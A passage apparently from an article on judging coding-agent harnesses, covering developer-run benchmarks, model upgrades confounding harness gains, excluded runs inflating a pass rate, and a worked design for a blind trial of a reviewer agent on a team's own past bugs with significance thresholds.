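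Developers also choose the tasks and the measure. Meiklejohn (2026) points out in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 7* that the ChatDev and MetaGPT teams reported contradictory results about each other's systems, and neither was obviously wrong. A harness tends to do well on the kind of task its builder had in mind, and the builder may also have tuned it on those tasks.

Microsoft tested a Copilot add-on for writing tests. The add-on makes the agent look for weak assertions, do a light form of mutation testing, and run the full test suite. On Microsoft's benchmark, Copilot completed 140 of 152 tasks with the add-on and 120 without it, using the same model. A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance, and the control makes this much better evidence than most vendors offer. But the add-on's developers measured its success themselves, and the result is about writing tests,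 not fixing bugs.

In a before-and-after comparison, gains from a better model can be mistaken for gains from the harness. If a team adds a reviewer in March and its tool switches to a stronger model in April, fewer bugs in May may have nothing to do with the reviewer. Better models can also make parts of a harness unnecessary. Anthropic removed parts of its own harness as its models improved, so a component that helped last year may now only add cost.

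Excluding runs without a valid score can also raise a harness's pass rate. In the DeepSeek test, Dash reported a 62.5% pass rate for a harness called Prime Agent, based on 24 runs. Six other runs had no valid score, two of them because the grader timed out on Prime Agent's very long sessions. Counting all six as failures would lower the rate to 50% and move Prime Agent from second place to joint sixth. Some of the six may have been successes, so the pass rate across all 30 runs is between 50% and 70%.

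### A trial on a team's own tasks

Suppose the shop's developers want to know whether to add a reviewer agent to their coding tool. They could find out with about 50 of their own past bug reports:

1. Choose the tasks by a fixed rule, such as the 50 most recently fixed bugs that have tests, before running any agent. Recent bugs are less likely to be in the model's training data.
2. Restore the code from before each fix, and remove the later history so that the agent can't look up the answer.
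3. Use the tests from the human fix as hidden tests, and have a developer add one or two cases, such as a refund. Confirm that the tests for the bug fail on the old code and that all of them pass on the human fix.
4. Compare three set-ups with the same model version: the ordinary agent, the agent with the reviewer, and the ordinary agent with a second attempt that costs about as much as the review. In the third, the project's visible tests choose between the two attempts.
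5. Run the set-ups in random order over the same few days. Count crashes, timeouts and empty patches as failures, and include their cost.
6. Have a developer who doesn't know which set-up wrote each patch decide whether to merge it, and record how long the decision takes.

This takes 150 runs, or 450 with three repetitions. The team should decide in advance which comparison matters most. With one run per task, the McNemar test needs these results to reach the usual 0.05 threshold:

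| Tasks on which two set-ups disagree | Smallest significant split | Lead on 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 to 0 | 12 points |
| 10 | 9 to 1 | 16 points |
| 15 | 12 to 3 | 18 points |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 20 points |

A trial of this size can therefore detect only a large gain in correctness. It can often show which setup costs more, because costs such as those in imec's test can differ by a factor of two. If adding the reviewer doubles the cost and the success rates are close, the team has a good reason to leave the reviewer out until there is better evidence.

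With three runs per task, the developers can compare the two set-ups' average success on each task. They then randomly swap the set-ups' labels within each task a few thousand times and count how often the gap between the set-ups is at least as large as the real one. If they try eight versions of the reviewer, they should choose the best on half of the tasks and report only its score on the other half, because its score on the tasks used to choose it will include some luck.

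Tests on past bugs don't show what happens after a merge. For the following two months, the team could assign each suitable new bug report to one of the set-ups at random, so that nobody can give the easy ones to the favoured harness. For each change, they would record the minutes of human review, whether anyone reverted it, and any bug traced to it within 30 days. When the model changes, they can rerun the same 50 tasks, adding newer bugs as the old ones appear in training data.
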